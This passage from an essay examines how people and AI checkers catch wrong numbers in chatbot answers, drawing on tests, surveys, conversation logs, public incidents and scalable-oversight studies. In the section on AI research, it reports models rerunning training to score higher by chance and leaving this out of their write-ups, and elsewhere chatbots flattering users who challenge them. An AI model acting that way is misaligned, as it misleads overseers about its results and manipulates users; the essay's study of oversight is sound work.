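Errors of set-up can be even smaller than slips. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple American tax returns. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every important line right on 32% of the returns, or on 52% if each line could be off by up to $5. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 from the percentage rates, but the instructions require people with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. The model did the arithmetic correctly, and using the wrong method caused an error of only 0.1%. All four models are more than a year old, so current ones may do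 better.

### How large an error each mistake produces

The next table sorts common mistakes by error factor and uses the simple formula to estimate how often someone would object to each. The slip, the poverty level and the copied digit come from the tests above, the cargo space comes from the chatbot experiment with SUVs, and the other examples are invented. For comparison, the same person would object to a correct number 5% of the time.

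| Mistake | Example | Error factor | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit slip | 4,858 for 4,898 | 1.01 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Figure for the wrong year | Poverty level of $15,060 for $14,580 | 1.03 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Miles for kilometres | A 7 km walk timed as 7 miles | 1.6 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| Wrong definition | Cargo space with the seats up | About 2 | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| Pounds for kilograms | A 70 kg man said to weigh 154 kg | 2.2 | 92% | 10% | 6% |
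| Extra digit when copying | 13,337,042 for 1,337,042 | 10 | Almost 100% | 50% | 16% |
| Yearly cost given as monthly | Electricity at €1,200 a month | 12 | Almost 100% | 56% | 18% |
| Milligrams for micrograms | 10 mg of a vitamin for 10 µg | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 84% |
| Invented statistic | The share of a town's residents who cycle to work | Varies | – | – | – |

Whether a user notices an error of about a factor of two depends on whether she knows the quantity from daily life. If the chatbot treats the 7 km to the lake as 7 miles, it will say the walk takes 135 minutes. The hotel guest would doubt this, because she expected 110 minutes at most. Nearly everyone would also notice if a chatbot confused pounds with kilograms and gave the weight of a man of ordinary build as 154 kg. Anyone who isn't a builder would probably miss the same mistake in an order of cement for a garden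 wall.

People with only a rough idea of a quantity can notice errors of a factor of ten or twelve, though they would still miss about half of them. Anyone who pays an electricity bill can reject a figure of €1,200 a month, but an office worker who reads a monthly figure for her company's software spending may not know whether it is really for a year.

The formula probably overestimates her chance of catching a mix-up between milligrams and micrograms. It assumes that she perceives 10 mg as a thousand times as much as 10 µg, but to many people both are just ten of something very small. The 10 is correct, so she has to notice the unit to catch the error. She might if she has a packet of the same vitamin at home labelled in µg.

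Some numerical mistakes are obvious only to professionals. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that treats a blood creatinine value of 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL, which is 88 times too high. Doctors would see at once that something was wrong because they know that healthy people have about 1 mg/dL, but most patients reading their own results would not.

A wrong definition is also hard to detect because looking the number up may seem to confirm it, which the factor doesn't capture. The 4Runner does have that much cargo space with its seats up, so someone may find the number on a reliable page and feel reassured. The same can happen when a salary is given before tax but should be after tax.

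Readers whose own knowledge is out of date can miss a chatbot's outdated figures and raise false alarms about correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by only 3% when it used the wrong poverty level for a tax form, but prices can double within a decade or two. A reader who last asked for a roofing quote fifteen years ago may accept a chatbot's price from that time and find today's price absurd.

An invented statistic has no typical error factor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way LLMs are trained would lead them to generate errors even if the training text contained none, and calls these errors "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". An invented number is thus a kind of guess. If the chatbot's guesses were about as good as the reader's and independent of them, she would object to 16% of the invented figures, whatever her spread. People have an s of about 0.5 for the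 populations of countries, so half of the invented populations would be wrong by a factor of more than two. As with other shared errors, she would object less often if she and the chatbot drew on similar sources.

### Rarer, or harder to see?

People often say that AI errors grow more plausible as models improve. This can mean that a smaller share of answers is wrong, or that a smaller share of the wrong answers looks wrong. A better model could change either share without changing the other.

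Good evidence shows that errors have become rarer. Slips appeared in more than a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers but in almost none of o3-mini's on the same kind of problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers to leading physics tests and found that the best models came close to a perfect score. Of the supposed errors they audited, 63% were faults in the tests. But *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that almost every model it tested still made mistakes on almost every set of simple questions, even after the researchers had removed the faulty questions.

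The evidence that errors are harder to see is much weaker. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators recognised fewer of a chatbot's errors when its answers were more plausible and fluent. The study compared different chatbots and prompts, not successive generations of a model, so it only indirectly suggests that errors will be harder to find if better models write more fluently. It also concerned text in general, not numbers specifically. Fluent wording doesn't change a number, although it may make readers less inclined to question it.

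*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that larger models knew more at the start of a response but deteriorated more as it went on. One fabrication tended to lead to the next, with little sign of this in the model's own uncertainty. A common automatic warning signal went off about 30% less often where fabrications were most concentrated. This is a problem for warnings that rely on the model's own probabilities, like the red figures for the Toyota. The finding doesn't show whether people would notice the errors.

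The copying errors that Shrestha and colleagues found fit the claim better. An extra digit makes a number about ten times too large, so a reader can catch the mistake. In samples of 100 answers with the largest numbers, four of the small models made between one and four copying errors each, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o made none. If larger models stop making such mistakes first, the remaining errors will be harder to notice. But the counts are very low, and three other small models also made no copying errors.

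For simple arithmetic, better tools may instead make the typical remaining error easier to see. Someone judging only the size of an answer would not notice 4,858 in place of 4,898, and a model that uses a calculator avoids many errors of this kind. The remaining errors come from setting up the calculation incorrectly, and they range from $3 on a tax bill to a blood value 88 times too high. If the calculator removes mainly small errors, a larger share of the rest will be large enough to notice.

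It is unknown which of these effects is stronger, because researchers who run tests like these mark answers as right or wrong and don't compare error factors across generations of models. They already have the data to do this and would only have to divide each wrong answer by the right one.

For the user, the drop in the number of errors matters more than how visible the remaining ones are. If a newer model makes a tenth as many errors, and all of them are too small to notice, she will still miss fewer than before, provided she used to catch fewer than nine in ten.

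## Surveys, observed conversations and reported incidents

Nobody can count the wrong numbers that people accept in everyday use, because outside experiments nobody knows which answers are wrong. The evidence on everyday use comes instead from people's own accounts of how often they check, records of conversations with chatbots, and mistakes that eventually became public.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. Of these, 42% sometimes asked for medical advice and 40% for information about diet and fitness. Many of the answers must contain a dose, a weight or a number of calories. Pew didn't ask whether people checked these figures, but several other pollsters have.

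### How often people say they check

The largest of these surveys, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Bailiwick Express' *An untameable beast*. Among employees who used AI at work, 56% said they verified the accuracy of its output before using it "most of the time" or "always". But 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes). The two answers are compatible because someone who verifies output most of the time may still sometimes use it unchecked.

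The newest poll is Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). In late May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults how often they checked AI answers against another source. The press release describes the results as shares of "Americans" in one sentence and of "users" in the next. A third of Americans have never used a chatbot, so if the 33% who check always or most of the time are a share of all adults, about half of those who have ever used one usually check. If they are a share of users, only a third do.

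F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026) and National Law Review's press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* are smaller sources that give less detail about their respondents. F-Secure sells security software.

| Survey | Who answered | Always check | Check regularly or most of the time | Rarely or never check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI at work | – | 56% | – |
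| Washington AI Network | American adults, or the users among them | 15% | 33% | 20% |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users | – | 30% | 36% |
| National Law Review | AI users | 17% | – | 12% |

(The fourth column includes people who always check.)

The two figures for "always" are close, while the others vary by a factor of two or three. Wording probably explains some of this, since "regularly" could mean checking every answer or just one a week. Employees may also have more reason to check than people planning a holiday, because a mistake could embarrass them in front of their boss.

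All these figures are probably too high, because people tend to exaggerate how often they do what they believe they ought to do. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of people said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that employees may have understated their careless use of AI, even in an anonymous survey. National Law Review reports that 46% of AI users manually check the sources cited by an AI tool. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a link.

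The surveys conflict on whether frequent users check more. In the Washington AI Network's poll, 34% of daily users always checked, more than twice the overall share. In National Law Review's figures, 14% of daily users did, slightly below the overall share. The Washington AI Network also found that 58% of the heaviest users had acted on an unchecked answer in the past week, compared with about a quarter of all adults. This doesn't show that heavy users are careless, because someone who acts on 20 answers a week and checks nine in ten of them still acts on two unchecked ones.

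None of these questions is about plausibility checks. A person who compares every number with what she knows, and looks up only the odd ones, might truthfully answer that she rarely checks against another source, so the surveys can't distinguish her from someone who believes every number.

In another Pew Research Center survey, about half of the Americans who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. Many people therefore have doubts without a researcher prompting them. It is unknown whether those doubts were justified, and a third of the people who got news from chatbots found it difficult to tell what was true.

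### What the logs record

Researchers can look at what people type instead of relying on self-reports. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) draws on 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. For each conversation, an AI model recorded whether the user had done any of 11 things, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code or something similar. Users gave more instructions in these conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in the others, and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, that facts may matter less in tasks such as designing a screen, or that people may test the result elsewhere. The data don't show which of these explanations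 apply.

Users were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Part of this link may be automatic, since a user who questions an answer has usually not accepted it.

Anthropic acknowledges that people may compare Claude's claims with their own knowledge without typing anything, which is what a plausibility check is. If the hotel guest reads "14 minutes", doubts it and opens a map, she leaves the same record as a guest who believes it and sets off. Anthropic also included only conversations with several exchanges, so neither guest would appear in the data if she asked just one question.

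ThePrint's headline about the study, *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI*, misreports the difference of 3.1 percentage points as a share of users. Few readers could object, because hardly anyone knows roughly what the share should be.

### How users challenge a chatbot

When people do object, their messages show what they compared the answer with. For a master's thesis in linguistics, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. Searches for words such as "wrong", and for repeated apologies by the chatbot, helped find 24 conversations in which users kept objecting to an error. Erdal looked only for long disputes, and the searches would have missed many of those, so the count doesn't measure how often users notice errors.

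Only one of the six conversations that the thesis analyses closely is about a wrong number. The chatbot gave the asteroid Perdix the catalogue number 11195, and agreed when the user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" The user must have known the number or looked it up, since a catalogue number has no expected size.

Other users tested the chatbot with questions they already knew the answers to. One asked for ancient Greek texts about laurels for Olympic athletes, and the chatbot quoted lines by the travel writer Pausanias. The user opened the page and couldn't find them, because the passage describes sculptures on a temple. After the chatbot repeated the lines, the user asked for the full text of the passage, and the chatbot invented a longer version. The log contains a complaint about the earlier answer, but the user left without responding to the last one.

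A test like this gives users feedback they seldom get otherwise. Before asking about the lake, the hotel guest could ask how long it takes to walk from her home to the station, which she already knows. But she would learn little about how well the AI answers other kinds of question, such as what a roof costs.

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for a plausibility check. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly said that 9791 was not a prime number. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and corrected itself. When they asked again, it went back to the wrong answer. A user who doubts a correct answer could get a wrong one by asking.

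Chatbots can also respond to doubt by arguing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which business consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the AI tried to persuade them, for example with flattery. Whether a chatbot changes its answer or defends it is therefore weak evidence about who is right.

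### Wrong numbers in public

In January 2023, the news site Futurism drew attention to an article on compound interest that the technology site CNET had produced with an AI tool. According to the article, a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest will earn $10,300 in the first year, which is about 34 times the correct amount of $300. CNET had said its editors reviewed such articles. It later corrected 41 of the 77 it had published.

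The account would contain $10,300 at the end of the year, but the tool presented that total as the interest earned. An editor who redid the calculation could also have got $10,300 and felt reassured, whereas asking whether a savings account can double someone's money in a year would have caught the mistake.

A smaller error appeared in a more public setting in February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by having it summarise the results of the clothing company Gap. The summary gave Gap's operating margin, the share of sales left as operating profit, as 5.9%, but Gap had reported 4.6%. The mistake attracted little notice until Dmitri Brereton, who wrote about search engines, compared the summary with Gap's report several days later. The error factor is only 1.3, and by the simple formula, even someone with a spread of 0.1 would object to such a figure less than a fifth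 of the time.

An advertisement that Google made for the 2025 Super Bowl showed its Gemini chatbot writing a description of Gouda for a cheese shop in Wisconsin. The description said that Gouda accounted for 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. The travel blogger Nate Hake objected that this couldn't be true and pointed to cheddar and mozzarella. He needed only a rough idea of what cheese people eat to see that the figure was too high.

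A Google executive replied that several websites gave the same figure, so looking it up could have misled a reader who rightly doubted it. Google removed the statistic from the advertisement. The Verge later reported that the description had been on the shop's website since 2020, before Gemini existed, so the chatbot may not have written it. Hake's check worked the same way whether a person or a chatbot had made the mistake.

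People also make such errors without AI. In 2024, the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household items, including kitchen utensils. The study estimated that a person using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms of one of these chemicals a day. It compared this with a reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a daily amount that American regulators consider unlikely to do harm. For an adult weighing 60 kg, it gave the limit as 42,000 nanograms, when the correct product is 420,000.

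So the estimated intake was about 8% of the limit, not 83%. The error passed peer review, and newspapers and magazines advised people to throw away their black spatulas. Then Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University who writes for the public, pointed out the missing zero, and the journal published a correction in December. The authors said that the mistake did not affect their overall conclusion.

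Few readers have any idea how many nanograms of a flame retardant are safe, so the limit would hardly surprise them. But the paper contained all the numbers needed to check it. Ten times 7,000 is already 70,000, so sixty times 7,000 can't be 42,000. Casting out nines would have missed the error, because dropping a zero doesn't change the sum of the digits. Schwarcz is a chemist, so the case doesn't show what a lay reader would notice, although this check takes no chemistry.

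These cases can't show how often people catch wrong numbers, because an error that nobody notices never becomes an incident. Published figures also have many readers, while most chatbot answers have only one. If each reader had a one in a thousand chance of noticing and reporting an error, a thousand independent readers would have a 63% chance of exposing it.

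## Overseeing AI work that is beyond the checker's intuition

Nate Hake could doubt the figure for Gouda because he had a rough idea of what cheese people eat. Few people have even a rough idea of how many steps a new algorithm needs or how likely a dam is to fail in a given year, and AI systems now produce such figures too.

Plausibility checks will probably protect people less as AI takes on work whose results few people, and sometimes nobody, could guess even roughly. People can doubt a number only if they have some idea of how large it should be, so wrong numbers in that work will pass unless something else stops them.

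A checker clearly needs a prior sense of a number's size. By the simple formula, someone whose spread (s) is 2, as for the weight of a cloud, objects to 7% of tenfold errors and 5% of correct numbers, so her objections barely help her distinguish the two. Estimating the number in parts helps only if she knows the parts.

When AI moves into unfamiliar work, people can check a smaller share of its output by intuition, but they don't get worse at checking familiar figures unless they also get out of practice. Suppose an office worker reads 100 AI-generated figures a week and has a sense of the right size for 80 of them. Her employer then introduces software that adds 400 figures about things she has never dealt with. She can now judge 80 figures out of 500, or 16% instead of 80%, but she can still judge an electricity bill as well as before.

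### An exponent just below 2

In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so doubling the list's length quadruples the number of steps. For decades researchers found only slight improvements, and many adopted the working hypothesis that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that hypothesis with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

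A reader could not tell from a sense of size whether 1.9992 is right. It differs from 2 by only 0.04%. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n². It falls to half of n² only when the list has around 10³⁷⁶ entries, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even these figures overstate the new method's advantage, because they leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

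Experts' prior expectation, based on decades of failed attempts, was wrong. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. A computer scientist who read the figure 1.9992 in the summer of 2026 would have had good reason to suspect a mistake, but it would have been a false alarm, like doubting the correct weight of a cloud.

No one supervised the discovery step by step. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm in a session of 16 million tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams later received the algorithm and worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it.

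### Whether people lose skills they stop using

People who let AI judge familiar things for them might also get worse at judging those things themselves. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI aid that detects possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

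Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the aid, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so something other than the aid may have changed between them. Zhou points out that the patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference should have made the detection rate rise rather than fall. On the other hand, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

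A later trial was better designed to detect a loss of skill and didn't find one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI aid, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
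|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change in the inexperienced group between the first and last phases. The aid helped these doctors while they used it, but they neither learned from it nor became worse.

A modest loss in polyp detection would fit both studies, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the aid's removal as before its introduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the aid than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

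Evidence from other doctors is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the result a reassuring signal.

Finding polyps is a visual skill, and people may keep or lose a sense of size differently. The hotel guest will still know how fast she walks, because she will keep walking to the station whatever she asks a chatbot. But someone who has asked a chatbot about every room she ever painted may never learn how much wall a litre of paint covers. Studies of experienced doctors can't detect this failure to learn, because the doctors already have the skill. People may also absorb the AI's mistakes, as they did in Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue samples.

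### Results that are hard to guess and easy to check

A result can be impossible to guess and still take only minutes to verify. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture was, roughly, that if such a formula is reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere.

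The mathematician Terence Tao prints the whole counterexample in three lines on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formula turns each of these three triples into (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Someone who knows only the result can't tell which triple it came from, so there is no way to undo the formula everywhere. A patient reader can confirm this with school fractions. For example, the first number of the result for (1, −3/2, 13/2) is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. To show that the formula can be undone near every point, one has to do another short calculation, which shows that a determinant is always −2.

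Anyone can check the example by putting the numbers in, without having to judge how surprising it is. Intuition would have counted against it. Tao reckons that 1,299 coefficients had to vanish at once, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 adjustable ones. He therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the formula. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent verification with the proof checker Isabelle. It is dated 20 July, the day Alpöge announced the result, and checks in Lean, another proof checker, appeared the same day.

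The 3SUM result rests on a long proof, so it has no three-line check. But a proof checker can verify a long proof as reliably as a short one if someone writes every step in its language. Anthropic had an internal model do this in Lean for the paper's main results, including the exponent of 1.9992. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to trust the model that found the algorithm or the model that wrote out the proof.

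People still have to check what the program proved. The exponent of 1.9992 applies to lists of whole numbers of limited size. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give an exponent of 1.998 for lists of real numbers, but they don't list that theorem among those checked in Lean, so readers have to rely on the written proof. The definitions need checking too, because if a formal statement counted multiplying two gigantic numbers as a single step, Lean could confirm a theorem about fast algorithms that meant little for real computers. Finding such a flaw requires knowledge of the field, but it is much less work than checking the proof.

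### Figures that nobody can settle soon

Most numbers have no proof, but people can compare many of them with independent data or wait to see what happens.

| Figure | Can a lay reader judge its size? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes for a 7 km walk | Yes | A map, or the walk itself |
| Jacobian counterexample | No | A short calculation |
| Exponent of 1.9992 for 3SUM | No | A computer-checked proof |
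| Tomorrow's electricity demand in a city | Rarely | Tomorrow's meter readings |
| Benefit of a new way to train AI | Rarely | New experiments |
| Final cost of a tunnel | Rarely | The bill, years later |
| Yearly chance that a dam fails | No | Centuries of records |

The argument about unfamiliar work is strongest for the last few rows. Suppose an AI system puts a dam's annual chance of failure at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The dam would still have a 37% chance of standing for a century, so a hundred safe years would hardly reveal the error. Engineers can pool the records of many dams, but then they have to decide which dams are similar enough to include.

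Forecasts are easier to test if the same system makes many of them about the near future. About one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance should happen. A single forecast of a country's population in 2070 can't be tested this way. Cost estimates are somewhere in between. A city planning a tunnel can compare the estimate with what similar tunnels cost, which would expose a tenfold error but probably not an estimate that is 40% too low.

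A reader who has only the write-up of an AI system's experiment can't repeat the work, though experiments may look easier to test than forecasts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a method for training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

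On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers allowed for slower training and counted only what the method itself contributed. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures.

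A plausibility check would miss a gain that comes from reporting only the best of several runs. Suppose a useless method leaves the average score unchanged, but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above average. A reader might expect a gain of that size from a modest improvement, and the score is a real measurement. It is misleading because the reader doesn't know it was the best of ten.

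Owen and Bye report that the researchers had to check every result. The researchers could read the models' transcripts, in which Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and they knew how much the human method had gained. A company that asks AI to study a new question can also read the transcripts, but it has no known answer to compare the result with. It can repeat the experiment with a fixed number of runs, but this is expensive.

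### Judges who know less than the AI

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested whether people can supervise answers they couldn't have produced themselves. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from specialist subjects and could question a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. They got about 75% right, compared with about 57% for people working alone and about 66% for the model alone.

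The judges in that experiment contributed knowledge as well as suspicion. Guessing among four options would have given them 25%, so they already knew a good deal. They could use that knowledge to question the model where its answer sounded wrong, which is close to a plausibility check.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI debaters had read the story, and each argued for a different answer. The human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

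These judges compared the two debaters' arguments, so they didn't need to know what happened in the story. Each debater had a reason to point out the other's mistakes, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. A dispute over a number in a company report could work the same way, since a program can confirm that the report contains the figure and the judge can decide whether it answers the question. But the yearly failure rate of a dam isn't written down anywhere for the debaters to quote.

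In the 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker LLMs in place of human judges and tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. Debate always worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with leaving the judge to answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

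Real disputes also involve judges with firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Debate made judgements about 10% more accurate overall, with a gain of about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5% for sceptics. A judge's prior beliefs help or hinder depending on whether they are correct, as they do when people check numbers.

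Xu and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlap with those of GPT-5-mini, which limits how much people's own answers could add to a more recent model. Even a rule that always picked the right answer whenever either the model or the majority of people had it would have raised accuracy only from about 69% to 78%. To do better, people would have to find answers with the AI's help that neither had alone, or recognise a mistake without knowing the right answer, as the hotel guest does when she doubts the 14 minutes.

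None of these experiments tested numerical claims separately or varied how wrong the numbers were. The judges mostly compared arguments, so the results are better evidence about people's reasoning than about their sense of how large a quantity should be. That may be encouraging, because people can compare arguments about quantities they have never encountered.

### AI systems as checkers

If people can't judge whether a figure is plausible, an AI could check it instead. An AI doesn't get tired, and it can compare figures with typical values for far more things than any one person knows. But it may rate its own mistakes as plausible.

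Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model, 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model labeled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The model caught about a third of its errors and raised few false alarms. Its signal-detection sensitivity was 1.67. The simple formula gives the same sensitivity for a person with an s of 0.5 who is checking numbers that are about seven times too high. About 84% of the model's objections were right, because a quarter of its answers were wrong. If a more accurate model had the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of its objections would be right, for the same base-rate reason that the hotel guest's doubts are less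 trustworthy.

The researchers also gave the model wrong answers that it hadn't produced. Its sensitivity was 5.08 when these were unrelated to the question, so it recognised almost all of them, but only 2.57 when they were hard to tell from the right answer. Its own errors were even harder to detect. Like the model, people checking numbers catch absurd errors most easily. But the experiment used trivia, so it didn't measure how large a numerical error would have to be before the model noticed.

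Checking still did some good, raising the model's accuracy to 79.2% when it could revise its answers. Kumaran and colleagues also found signals inside the model that predicted which revisions would succeed somewhat better than chance, though its stated confidence did not predict this. Developers might one day use such signals for warnings like the red figures for the Toyota.

Like a person, an AI checker can raise false alarms when its knowledge is out of date. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the week of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source.

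Some numerical errors can be caught without outside knowledge because the document contradicts itself. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to an AI conference and had two LLMs review them. Some of these errors changed a figure in the abstract or introduction so that it conflicted with the results. For example, a method might be 2.5 times as fast in the abstract and 2.25 times as fast in the results. These figures differ by a factor of only about 1.1, so neither would look implausible by its size, but a reviewer who compares the two passages can see the conflict.

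| Numerical contradictions noticed | Text only | Text and figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1% | 3% |
| Pixtral-Large | 36% | 20% |

These rates come from an ordinary request for a review. Across all kinds of error, the models detected 12.1% with that request and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify. As with the wallpaper task and human respondents, telling a model to look for errors helps, though 78% of errors still got through. Both models are well behind the current best, so newer ones may catch more.

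The audit gives no false-alarm rate, but half of the reviews based on text alone invented descriptions of figures the model had never received. The models' scores were also of little use for identifying weak papers. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected manuscripts an average of 3.4 out of 10, while both models averaged at least 7.

An ordinary program may be a better checker for contradictions like these. It could flag any figure that a document gives twice with different values. An LLM might help match sentences that are about the same quantity, and a person could then review each flagged pair without knowing how large the figure should be.

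### Do people and AI miss the same errors?

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a person catches 30 of 100 wrong numbers and an AI catches 36. Together they catch about 55 if their successes are unrelated, but only 36 if the AI catches everything the person does.

The figures in this example are close to two real ones from very different tasks. Pixtral-Large detected 36% of the numerical contradictions in text-only manuscripts, and participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rejected about 30% of answers whose explanations contradicted them. Both the model and the participants therefore tended to overlook numbers that don't fit together. Alharbi did not give the altered manuscripts to human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would overlook the same contradictions as the model.

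The other weaknesses of people and AI overlap only partly. Both fall for tempting wrong answers, but a person can also be tired or hurried, and an AI may lack information about a discovery from last week that a person has heard of. An engineer who has measured a dam can also bring evidence that no model supplied. The two reviewing models differed sharply on numerical contradictions, which suggests that the choice of AI checker matters.
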